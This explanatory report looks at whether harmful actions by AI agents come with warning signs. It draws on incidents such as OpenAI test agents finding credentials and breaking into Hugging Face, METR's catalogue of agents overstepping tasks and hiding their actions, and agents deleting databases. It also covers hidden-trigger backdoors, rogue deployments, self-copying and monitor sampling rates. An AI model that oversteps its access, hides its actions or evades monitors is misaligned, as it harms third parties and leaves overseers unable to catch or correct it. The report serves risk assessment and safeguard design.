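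Nobody could have known in May which company the agents would break into. The agents asked one another for material from Hugging Face on 8 July, found login credentials for it on 10 July and began the intrusion on 11 July. That left about three days to warn Hugging Face, although there had been nine weeks to fix the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI's prompt response on 5 and 6 July was only partial. It closed the routes that the agents had used, but it let the tests resume with the same kind of agents, which still had a strong incentive to find the answers. Within about a day, they were on the internet again.

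OpenAI's monitoring did not discover the intrusion either. Hugging Face found it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity directed at OpenAI's internal systems. Investigators made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service.

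OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on some of the agents' work. The reviewer had not been running in the test environment, but it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging evidence of its sensitivity. However, OpenAI chose work that it already knew contained misconduct, so the result does not show how often the reviewer would flag agents that were hacking only what they were supposed to hack.

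### Claude Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute

The incident in which analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology found three of their seven indicators is harder to classify. It involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and happened during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

The analysts found three indicators in one incident, which suggests that there were signs to detect, but they found them afterwards, and the number of indicators doesn't show when each one appeared. If all three appeared in the same few minutes as the unauthorised act, they would help an investigator classify the incident but wouldn't have helped anyone prevent it. The model's upload of malicious software showed that its written reasoning isn't always a reliable sign either.

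### METR's catalogue

A larger collection of incidents might show what is typical, which is hard to tell from individual cases. The largest collection here is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. It lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention.

METR drew the incidents from three sources. It took 18 from its own tests of models that AI companies had shared with it, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated. Another 24 came from public documents that METR had an AI agent search, with 21 in Anthropic's recent reports on its models and three in an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and believes that most of the public cases happened in real use.

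METR scored each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). The agent did some of both in 25 of the 44 cases. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

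METR's grades are encouraging for log monitoring, but they measure how hard each act would have been to discover or stop, not how long before the act the first sign appeared. An agent that deletes a database and leaves a complete record is easy to catch but may be impossible to stop. Also, OpenAI's monitoring tool caught its agents on 27 June, but the intrusion still happened two weeks later.

Also, an agent that succeeded in erasing its tracks would be the least likely to appear in such a list. The 44 cases aren't a random sample, and even if they were, finding no successful erasure among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about 8%. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed.

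Nearly half of the cases in the catalogue come from Anthropic's reports, which may only reflect that Anthropic publishes more about its models' misconduct than other companies do. The catalogue also leaves out accidents, because METR counts only deliberate acts. The September deletion would not qualify, since the agent believed it was clearing out a test folder. The PocketOS case is harder to classify, because the agent chose to delete something without permission but later said it hadn't meant to touch the live data.

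METR first assembled the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a broader assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and explained how they monitored the models.

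METR concluded that the agents it assessed in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it very hard to shut down. Unlike a deletion, a rogue deployment has to keep running, so people have time to find it after it starts. METR expected agents to become substantially better at protecting such a deployment within months, and the models it assessed are no longer the leading ones.

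METR says that each company could remove confidential information about itself and, until it approved what METR would publish, could withdraw without any public notice. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies. METR's account is better informed than anything an outsider could write from public documents, but if it doesn't mention a particular kind of incident, that may be because a company removed the information.

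### How common unannounced harm is

The deletions show that an agent can do real damage during ordinary work while giving a monitor little to notice. But a handful of reports can't establish how often this happens, because nobody knows how many comparable tasks agents completed safely in the same months.

Counts of publicly reported cases don't show whether fast or slow incidents are more common, because the two kinds become public at different rates. Suppose that in one year agents cause 100 sudden deletions and 20 slow intrusions. If newspapers report 5% of the deletions and half of the intrusions, readers will see five deletions and ten intrusions. They would conclude that most harmful incidents give plenty of warning, although five in six gave almost none.

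Published incidents could instead make sudden harm look more common than it is. A developer who loses everything in two minutes has a striking story to tell, and Crane posted his partly to warn other customers. A company that notices an intrusion and stops it after a week may never disclose it.

Investigators also search harder for signs in some cases than in others. OpenAI brought in outside experts and reviewed months of records, which let it date an agent's first suspicious act to a single day in May. Nobody did a similar review for the developer's files. Some of the difference between "nine weeks of signs" and "no signs" may therefore come from how hard people searched, although it is hard to see what a longer search would have found in the clean-up script case.

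The known fast cases were mostly errors, and the damage was limited. PocketOS got its data back, and the September deletion hurt one developer. None of the harm seems to have been deliberate. METR's catalogue does include deliberate misconduct, including concealment, but it wasn't designed to record how suddenly the agents acted. These sources therefore document no case of an agent deliberately causing severe harm in a single step without warning.

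The damage was limited more by what the agents could reach than by how they behaved. An agent that confuses a link with a folder makes the same mistake, with the same lack of warning, whether the link leads to one developer's files or a hospital's records.

To estimate how often agents cause harm without earlier signs, researchers would need cases not chosen for being dramatic. For example, several companies could record every unwanted deletion by their agents for a year, however small, along with the time of the first sign that a monitor could have detected. They would also need to record how often the same signs appeared in work that ended well. OpenAI's timeline shows when the first sign appeared in one incident, but none of the published accounts reports how often such signs appeared in work that ended well.

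## Whether failed attempts or a clean record can stand in for warning signs

A single harmful act may come without warning, but a popular AI model runs as thousands of copies that carry out millions of tasks. If the model is prone to harmful acts, some copies should try one and fail, or do minor damage, before any copy causes a disaster. Those failures could then serve as a warning. AI developers rely on this argument and on a related one, that a model which has worked for a long time without causing serious harm is probably safe.

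### Visible failures in Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic (2025) made the first argument in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed whether the model Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and it was bad at hiding what it was doing. In one test, it had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without getting caught, but it could not avoid mentioning the side task when it wrote out its reasoning.

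Anthropic therefore expected that a model attempting complicated sabotage would "fail visibly often enough for us to notice". A few unambiguous attempts could lead the company to stop using the model for important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely.

The argument relies on difficult tasks producing errors, so it is weaker for easy tasks. Anthropic accepted this, finding strong reassurance about harm that would take long, reliable and hidden effort, but "less reassurance" about harm that could result from "one-off actions".

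The report examined nine pathways to catastrophe and rated each by how often the model would have to misbehave and how hard the hardest step would be. Only one pathway, leaking the company's secrets onto the internet, was low on both counts. Opus 4 would need little skill or persistence to leak something it could already read. Anthropic rated its monitoring as weak protection against this, and thought its leak investigations might uncover a slow series of leaks but not prevent a large sudden one. It relied more on the model's apparent lack of any tendency to leak. In a small test, Opus 4 came across documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company, and it leaked nothing in 110 runs.

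Even when a harmful action needed little preparation, Anthropic saw a significant chance that most early attempts would fail visibly, because agents of that generation often struggled with unfamiliar tools outside a single computer or codebase. As agents improve, they struggle less with such tools, so failed attempts provide less warning.

Anthropic judged leaks the pathway most likely to lead to a significant incident, though it expected them to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the other pathways. Its risk reports of February and August 2026 list eight main pathways and no longer include leaks. Leaving leaks out is defensible in an assessment of catastrophic risk, but it removes the pathway to which the failed-attempts argument applied least well.

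METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low and disagreed mainly about simple acts. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its written reasoning, partly because training had put some pressure on the model not to reveal such thoughts. A model probably has to write down some of its plan for a long campaign of sabotage, but it may not need to write anything down before sending a single file. METR still considered significant hidden misbehaviour unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and people's experience with earlier models.

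### Repeated attempts and irreversible harm

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report sets the argument out as a chain. It applies to models used inside the company and to harm that staff could still reverse:

1. A model inclined to cause such harm will probably try several times.
2. Many of these attempts will happen where Anthropic monitors its models.
3. The monitors will probably detect at least one.
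4. Anthropic will then probably limit the harm.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi doubts that a dangerous attempt would stand out from the milder misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If engineers see agents exceed their instructions every week, they may treat a dangerous attempt as another routine case.

The chain can't cover irreversible harm, because detecting a later attempt doesn't help if an earlier one succeeded. Anthropic therefore treats such harm separately. It argues that an irreversible catastrophe would probably require a model to copy itself to outside computers or to keep an unauthorised deployment running inside the company, and that staff would probably stop either one in time. thezvi is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from copying themselves.

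Both of those are long operations with many steps. Publishing a secret or destroying the only copy of a dataset is also irreversible, but an agent can do either in one step. Neither half of Anthropic's argument fits that case well, because the first depends on having time to repair the harm and the second depends on the harm taking time to carry out.

The argument also depends on Anthropic's claim that its models have only weak covert capabilities for undermining oversight. A model that knew where the monitors were, and misbehaved only elsewhere, might fail many times unseen. According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Anthropic's evidence is that models do badly in tests of reasoning without writing the reasoning down, leaving things out of what they write, disguising their actions and choosing when to act.

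The pilot report included an early test of the last of these. Opus 4 was extremely bad at misbehaving rarely enough to escape spot checks, but Anthropic found it "somewhat competent" when monitored and unmonitored work differed obviously. Opus 4 is much weaker than today's models.

Besides, an agent that is hopeless at hiding a month of sabotage may still delete a database before anyone reads its log.

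### Why the rating rose

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage as very low, and Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5's alignment risk the same rating in June. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the rating rose to "low" in August.

Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" mainly because of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 and other models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real targets on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had become less certain of them. thezvi agrees with the change and would have chosen "low" even if he had accepted all of Anthropic's central claims.

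To some extent, this is how the failed-attempts argument should work. Limited incidents came before any catastrophe, people noticed them, and the developer revised its estimate. But people were slow to notice. thezvi points out that Anthropic began the review that found its first three incidents only because of events at OpenAI. US Rep. Casar's office asked in a letter whether Anthropic could now affirm that these three were the only incidents, but there were others.

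### How often a failure comes first

A simple formula shows when failures are likely to give a warning. Suppose that each attempt causes the harm with probability q, and that people notice a failed attempt with probability d. If a failure goes unnoticed, nothing changes and the agent, or another copy of it, eventually tries again. The sequence ends with either a success, which has probability q at each attempt, or a noticed failure, which has probability d(1 − q). The chance that the noticed failure comes first is therefore

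d(1 − q)/(q + d(1 − q)).

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (q) | Every failure noticed (d = 1) | 80% noticed (d = 0.8) | 0.2% noticed (d = 0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 94% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 44% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 8% | 0.02% |

When an act is hard, people are likely to see a failure before the first success, provided they notice most failures. If an agent succeeds in only 5% of attempts, 19 failures precede the first success on average, and people who notice 80% of them would see about 15. When an act is easy, even noticing every failure doesn't help much, because the chance of a warning is at most 1 − q, where q is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

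Access affects q directly. Suppose the software company's agent would have to break into the customer database to delete it, and would succeed in one attempt out of 20. An engineer then gives the agent permission to delete records, and q rises to 0.9. The permission also lowers the chance of seeing a failed attempt before a successful one, from 94% to 8%.

Monitors often read only a sample of the work, so the last column of the table is less pessimistic than it may look. ai.rud.is lists the rates at which Anthropic monitors its internal traffic. One monitor reads all the written reasoning from common types of agent, and another reads 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents. For other internal traffic in which models use tools, the rate is 0.2%, and this category included cybersecurity incidents. If a monitor read 0.2% of the work and detected every failure in that sample,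 d would be 0.002. The true figure may be higher, because a user or a victim can also notice a failure.

In an incident from the August report that belongs at the bottom of the table, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. No automated monitoring covered the agent or the helpers it started, and one helper deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, people learned of the agents from the deletion. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the helpers from skipping permission checks.

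The formula also assumes that people act on the first failure they notice. If they wait for three, the 94% figure falls to 83%, and the 8% figure falls to about 0.05%. OpenAI saw several signs of misbehaviour before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but its response to each was too limited to prevent the intrusion.

### Rare triggers and simultaneous attempts

Some models may misbehave only in unusual situations. Qureshi describes research on models that pass standard safety evaluations but misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, in one case a mention of the sea. Evaluators who don't know the trigger have no reason to test for it.

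Suppose one task in ten million contains the trigger. A developer that runs 100,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but if users give the model a billion tasks a year, the model will encounter it about 100 times a year. If the harmful act is hard, the model will probably fail the first few times, and users may report those failures, whereas an easy act will probably cause harm the first time.

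Anthropic argued in 2025 that strange situations would rarely coincide with the best opportunities for sabotage, and that a model thrown off its usual behaviour would probably act less competently and less subtly. This is plausible for sabotage that takes skill, but an agent doesn't need to be competent or subtle to delete records it has permission to delete.

A trigger might also be linked to the opportunity. thezvi suggests that a model might act when it is confident that it is not in a test, or when it has enough power to gain a lot. The attempts most likely to fail would then never happen, and q would be high for those that did. Anthropic considered a treacherous turn of this kind in its pilot report, but thought it would require awareness and reasoning that were implausibly strong for models of that time.

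Failed attempts by many copies give useful warning only if the attempts are spread out over time. Suppose 100 copies receive the same faulty update and all attempt the same act within a minute, each with a 5% chance of success. Engineers will notice about 76 of the roughly 95 failures, but by then about five attempts will have succeeded. The chance of at least one success is 99.4%. If the attempts came a week apart and engineers responded promptly to the first failure they noticed, the chance of harm would be 6%.

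A shared fault or input would be enough, so the copies wouldn't need to conspire. Anthropic reports that each of its cybersecurity incidents involved a single copy of Claude and that no copy tried to coordinate with other agents. This is some reassurance about conspiracies, but not about shared faults.

### Minor damage and "warning shots"

The reply is stronger for accidents. An easy act can still do little damage most of the time, because most agents work on things that matter only to a few people. Suppose agents delete the wrong files now and then, and one such accident in 1,000 destroys something irreplaceable. If people notice 80% of the minor accidents, q in the formula is 0.001, and the chance that they notice one before the first severe accident is 99.9%.

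Minor accidents can serve as warning signs of severe ones only if both have the same cause and occur in random order. The accidental deletion of a developer's 48,218 files met those conditions, but harm by an agent that deliberately waited for a valuable target would not.

People also have to learn from the small accidents, and there is disagreement about whether they would. In AI safety, a "warning shot" is an incident that alarms people but leaves them able to respond. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book, advises against waiting for a clear warning.

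Yudkowsky and Soares argue that danger may not grow in proportion to ability. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no behaviour that is alarming but harmless. The most capable systems wouldn't make clumsy attempts, so any disaster that served as a warning would probably involve a weaker system. People could then draw the wrong lesson, for instance that they need better AI for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers still dispute whether it began with a laboratory leak, but even that possibility did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research.

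*Will there be warning shots?* describes developers responding to an AI model's misbehaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. By contrast, after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA engineers traced the probable causes, and six of the seven spacecraft that the agency later sent to land on the Moon did so. If retraining removes only a model's clumsy attempts, there are fewer visible failures but the tendency remains, and a developer could mistake the loss of a warning for an improvement.

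The August 2025 supplement calls the response to earlier signs "a collective shrug". That no longer describes Anthropic, which in 2026 searched its records, published what it found and raised its estimate of the risk. But Axios reported that the company was not slowing its AI development broadly. So far, the incidents have affected what Anthropic discloses more than how fast it develops AI.

### What a clean record can show

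The value of a clean record, meaning a period of use in which nobody observed serious harm, depends on its length. If each action causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n actions are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", under which n comparable trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A higher rate would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time.

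If an AI model has performed a million actions without serious harm, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as three in a million. If the model then performs a billion actions a year, its clean record is compatible with up to 3,000 serious harms a year. Lowering that limit to one a year would require three billion actions without serious harm, which would take three years.

The leak test of Claude Opus 4 found no leaks in 110 runs, made up of 11 scenarios run ten times each. By the same rule, the leak rate would be below about 2.7% if the runs were independent. If leaking depended mostly on the scenario, the runs were closer to 11 separate trials, and the upper limit is about 24%. Anthropic wrote that its methods were far from able to rule out rare behaviour that takes only a single session.

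Ricky Butler and George Finelli addressed this problem for software such as aircraft flight controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Such software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They concluded that testing could not demonstrate such reliability. Combining several separately written versions doesn't solve the problem, because engineers would have to show that the versions fail independently, and testing can't establish that at such low rates either.

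Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone with almost no prior knowledge of a program's failure rate should believe after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After a year without failure, the chance of another such year is therefore only one half. If the formula is applied to actions instead of hours, a model with a million harmless actions has about a 0.1% chance of getting through the next billion without harm. Someone with good independent reasons to trust the model would put the chance higher, but because of those reasons rather than the record.

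AI models have an advantage over flight software because a million copies can accumulate three billion hours of use in about four months. But the copies share the same faults and often receive similar tasks, so a billion hours of their work provides far fewer than a billion independent hours of evidence.

### METR and the weeks without a major incident

METR relied partly on a clean record when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident in that conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". Its main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misalignment were. The model might have recognised some of the tests, and the tests had missed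 some minor misbehaviour, which gave METR the impression that there might be more.

METR does not always endorse Anthropic's reports. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support the conclusion that this risk was very low.

The weeks of public use are reasonable evidence that the model doesn't often do serious harm, since many people would have seen the results, but they are weak evidence about rare harm. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, four weeks without a major incident would on their own give only a 7% chance of a further year without one. METR had much other evidence, so its confidence didn't rest on this figure.

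A clean record in public use is also weak evidence about the risk from internal use. Anthropic has said that it expects much of the danger to come from models used inside the company, where they tend to receive powerful access first. When a student asks Opus 4.6 to check an essay, the result adds to the public record but provides almost no evidence about what the model would do with access to Anthropic's research systems.

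In its review of the 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, which it thought would make arguments from "not finding any concerning incidents" more convincing. A list of minor incidents gives a reviewer some evidence that the developer would have recorded a major one.

### New models and new permissions

The rule of three applies only to comparable trials. Suppose the software company's agent has performed a million actions, but only 2,000 of them came when it had permission to delete records and faced an obstacle that deletion might have removed. For this harm, n is 2,000, and the upper limit on the rate is 0.15% per opportunity instead of three in a million. If the company granted the permission yesterday, n may be zero.

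A new model version raises the same difficulty for every kind of harm. The pilot report lists changes that would call its conclusions into question, including almost any newly trained version, an improvement in reasoning equal to about three months of progress at early 2025 rates, and a fivefold increase in a major type of training. Anthropic gathered most of the evidence by August 2025 and finished the report in October. By then it had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover.

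An older model's record still has some value. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was similar enough to its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that experience with Sonnet 3.7 could inform expectations about Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7 had not behaved very differently in real use than in tests. But if there is a 1% chance that a new version differs from the old one in some dangerous way, even a perfect record for the old version can't reduce that chance, because the record contains no trials of the change.

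Short trials of a new model can miss concerning behaviour. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it used Claude Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Staff had found it hard to reproduce long tasks on networked systems in so short a time.

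A record can be clean because nothing was being recorded. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters were off for eleven months, until April 2026, for the contractors who give feedback on its models. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. An absence of flags in those 133 million exchanges was therefore no evidence that the contractors' requests were harmless.

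Anthropic later got better evidence by running a different filter over the transcripts it had kept. The filter flagged 62 transcripts that were not deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

### The anthropic shadow

Humanity also has a clean record, since nothing has yet made it extinct. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people can't read the risk of extinction directly from this record. ("Anthropic" here refers to the existence of observers, not the company.) Nobody can observe that their own species died out earlier, so the history people can study contains no asteroid impacts or volcanic eruptions large enough to have prevented human existence. Estimates of how often such disasters happen may therefore be too low.

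Critics reply that survival is evidence of lower risk. Suppose humanity had either a 1% or a 90% chance of dying out by now, and the two hypotheses seemed equally likely at first. Survivors see no extinction in either case, but survival was 99% likely under the first hypothesis and only 10% under the second. Counting survival as evidence lowers the probability of the more dangerous hypothesis from 50% to about 9%. Jessica Taylor, in *SSA Rejects Anthropic Shadow, Too* (2023), argues that the two main rules for reasoning from one's own existence both support counting it.

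A similar example from the philosopher John Leslie makes the critics' view easier to accept. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of 50 marksmen could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

The dispute matters only for harm that would leave nobody to record it. A company that loses its database can still report the loss, so the anthropic shadow gives no reason to adjust counts of ordinary accidents with AI agents.

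## Safeguards that do not depend on a warning

An organisation can make harm less likely or less lasting without first seeing a warning sign. The software company could take away its agent's permission to delete records, require a second approval for deletions, check each deletion when the agent proposes it, delay deletions or keep separate backups. These safeguards work against mistakes as well as deliberate harm.

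Developers publish little about safeguards that do not depend on a warning. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described how a system records or monitors what an agent does, but only six described where the agent stops for a check, and only two described how anyone could recover from a mistake. Companies may have safeguards that they don't describe.

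### Removing standing permissions

A standing permission is one that an agent holds whether or not its current task requires it. Security engineers try to avoid such permissions under the principle of least privilege. Least privilege is the first of ten principles for managing agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities. The report's version gives an agent only the access its current task needs, changes that access with the task, and requires explicit authorisation for any increase.

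Removing a permission makes the harmful act require preparation again. Suppose the software company's agent deletes closed accounts once a month. An engineer could give it permission to delete those accounts and withdraw the permission after an hour. At any other time, the agent would have to ask for the permission or get it some other way, and a monitor could notice either.

The agent deleted the PocketOS database using a token that covered everything in the customer's account, the widest scope that the hosting company, Railway, offers. Abdelwahab writes that a narrower kind existed, but that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make clear which one to choose.

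The developer who lost 48,218 files needed a limit on where the agent could delete files. A sandbox (an isolated environment) that confined the agent to the test folder would probably have stopped it from following the links to his working files. A time limit wouldn't have helped, because the agent needed to delete files to do its job.

The main drawback is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network break the isolation. People often avoid this work by granting broad permissions. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing rules for its commands, and most of these rules let the agent run almost anything.

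Sandboxes can also fail. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a configuration error let one of Meta's models reach the internet and compromise another company's systems. It recommends that independent assessors working inside AI companies test sandboxes directly and check whether agents can get more access than their tasks need.

### The two-person cockpit rule

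Requiring a second approval prevents any one person or agent from acting alone. Aviation regulators have argued for more than a decade about a similar safeguard.

After the Germanwings crash in 2015, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant can be the second person. The attendant can't fly the plane but can let the pilot back in.

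Many pilots disliked the rule. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) reports 3,784 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the results, EASA also analysed a smaller set of 268 responses that included all the airlines, authorities and trade associations. Of these, 165 did not consider the measure effective and appropriate, while 81 did. Respondents most often objected that the rule made flying less secure, and they also mentioned distraction and extra work for cabin crew. The survey measured opinion, and EASA warned that the respondents might not be representative.

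In July 2016, EASA relaxed its two-person cockpit recommendation and let airlines decide after assessing the risks themselves. German airlines dropped the rule the following April. According to the Associated Press (2017), their trade association objected to the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door", which might help an attacker get in. DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017) reports that the association counted 1,074 hijackings since 1931 and only four pilot suicides. The association also argued that a flight attendant in the cockpit couldn't help passengers in an emergency. The airlines promised more mental health checks and psychological support instead.

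The comparison with hijackings is weaker than it looks. Many hijackings happened before airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors, and the total doesn't show how many more would result from opening the door slightly more often. But the association was right that a safeguard against one danger can increase another.

EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (May 2026) reinstated the two-person policy as the preferred approach, mainly because a pilot who is alone may become incapacitated. One case it cites is a Lufthansa flight in February 2024. The co-pilot fainted while the captain was in the lavatory, and the plane flew for nearly 10 minutes without an active pilot, according to The Express Tribune's *Lufthansa flight left pilotless for 10 minutes* (2025). The captain had to use an emergency code to get back into the cockpit.

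EASA also cites experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the policy is mandatory, and at European airlines that adopted it voluntarily. It concludes that the policy hasn't created risks greater than that of a pilot locked out of the cockpit. However, the recommendation isn't binding. It exempts planes with no spare cockpit seat and flights with fewer than two cabin crew, and national authorities may accept equally safe alternatives.

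Nobody can measure how many crashes the two-person cockpit rule prevents, because such crashes are too rare. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on predicting them. When one pilot leaves the cockpit, the flight attendant who comes in can open the door without knowing whether the remaining pilot has fainted or intends to crash.

### Approval fatigue

The second approver of an AI agent's actions is often the user, who is asked whether to allow a command. After enough harmless requests, people start to approve them without reading them. Casper and Mindermann call this approval fatigue and note that several AI companies have identified it as a weakness.

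Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of such prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

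The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

In this experiment, requiring the testers' approval as well as the automated check's would have added little protection, because the testers rejected only six commands that the check had allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

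Many users also turn approval prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. If an organisation asks for approval too often, its users may disable the prompts, leaving the agent to act without approval.

A better approach is to ask for human approval rarely and at the right moment. Shi and DiFranzo argue for checks before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, because a check after a payment or a sent message comes too late. Casper and Mindermann cite guidance from Singapore's government that lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. If the software company's agent runs 1,000 commands a day and five of them delete records, an engineer could examine those five properly.

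Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype built by the self-driving company Nuro, in which a small AI model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person.

Users seem willing to think about larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. They may reject some plans because they are poor rather than dangerous, so the difference doesn't show that people are good at recognising danger.

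### Checking the proposed action

An automated check has to judge each consequential command in context, because deleting a folder, for example, may be what the user asked for or may do serious damage.

Anthropic's check lets through ordinary edits within the user's project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. An AI model examines the remaining actions in two stages. The first is fast and designed to err toward flagging actions, and in the second the model reasons more carefully about the flagged ones. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a plausible but mistaken explanation can't affect its decision.

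Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more unwanted actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The later experiment's 89% success rate isn't necessarily an improvement, because the commands in that experiment were clearly dangerous.

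In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A better detector of dangerous commands wouldn't prevent these misses, because the hard part is knowing what the user meant.

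False alarms are less disruptive here than when a monitor suspends an agent, because an agent that is told its action was blocked usually finds another way to do the task. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

The check would also block an agent that reacts to a login error by searching for other credentials, as the PocketOS agent did. That search was a warning sign of the deletion, so checking actions and looking for precursors can overlap.

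Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that the check is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Delays before destructive commands

A delay gives a low-preparation action the lead time it otherwise lacks. Holding every deletion for 48 hours adds 48 hours to L in the timing formula. If the software company reviews pending deletions once a day and needs an hour to cancel one, at least one review will come in time.

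Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway delayed deletions only when they were made through its website. On 13 April 2026, 11 days earlier, another customer lost a storage volume after software requested its deletion. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the company's documentation stated.

After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to such requests. According to Abdelwahab, it also began delaying the deletion of backups and planned to make each token's scope clearer. He describes the general aim as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast.

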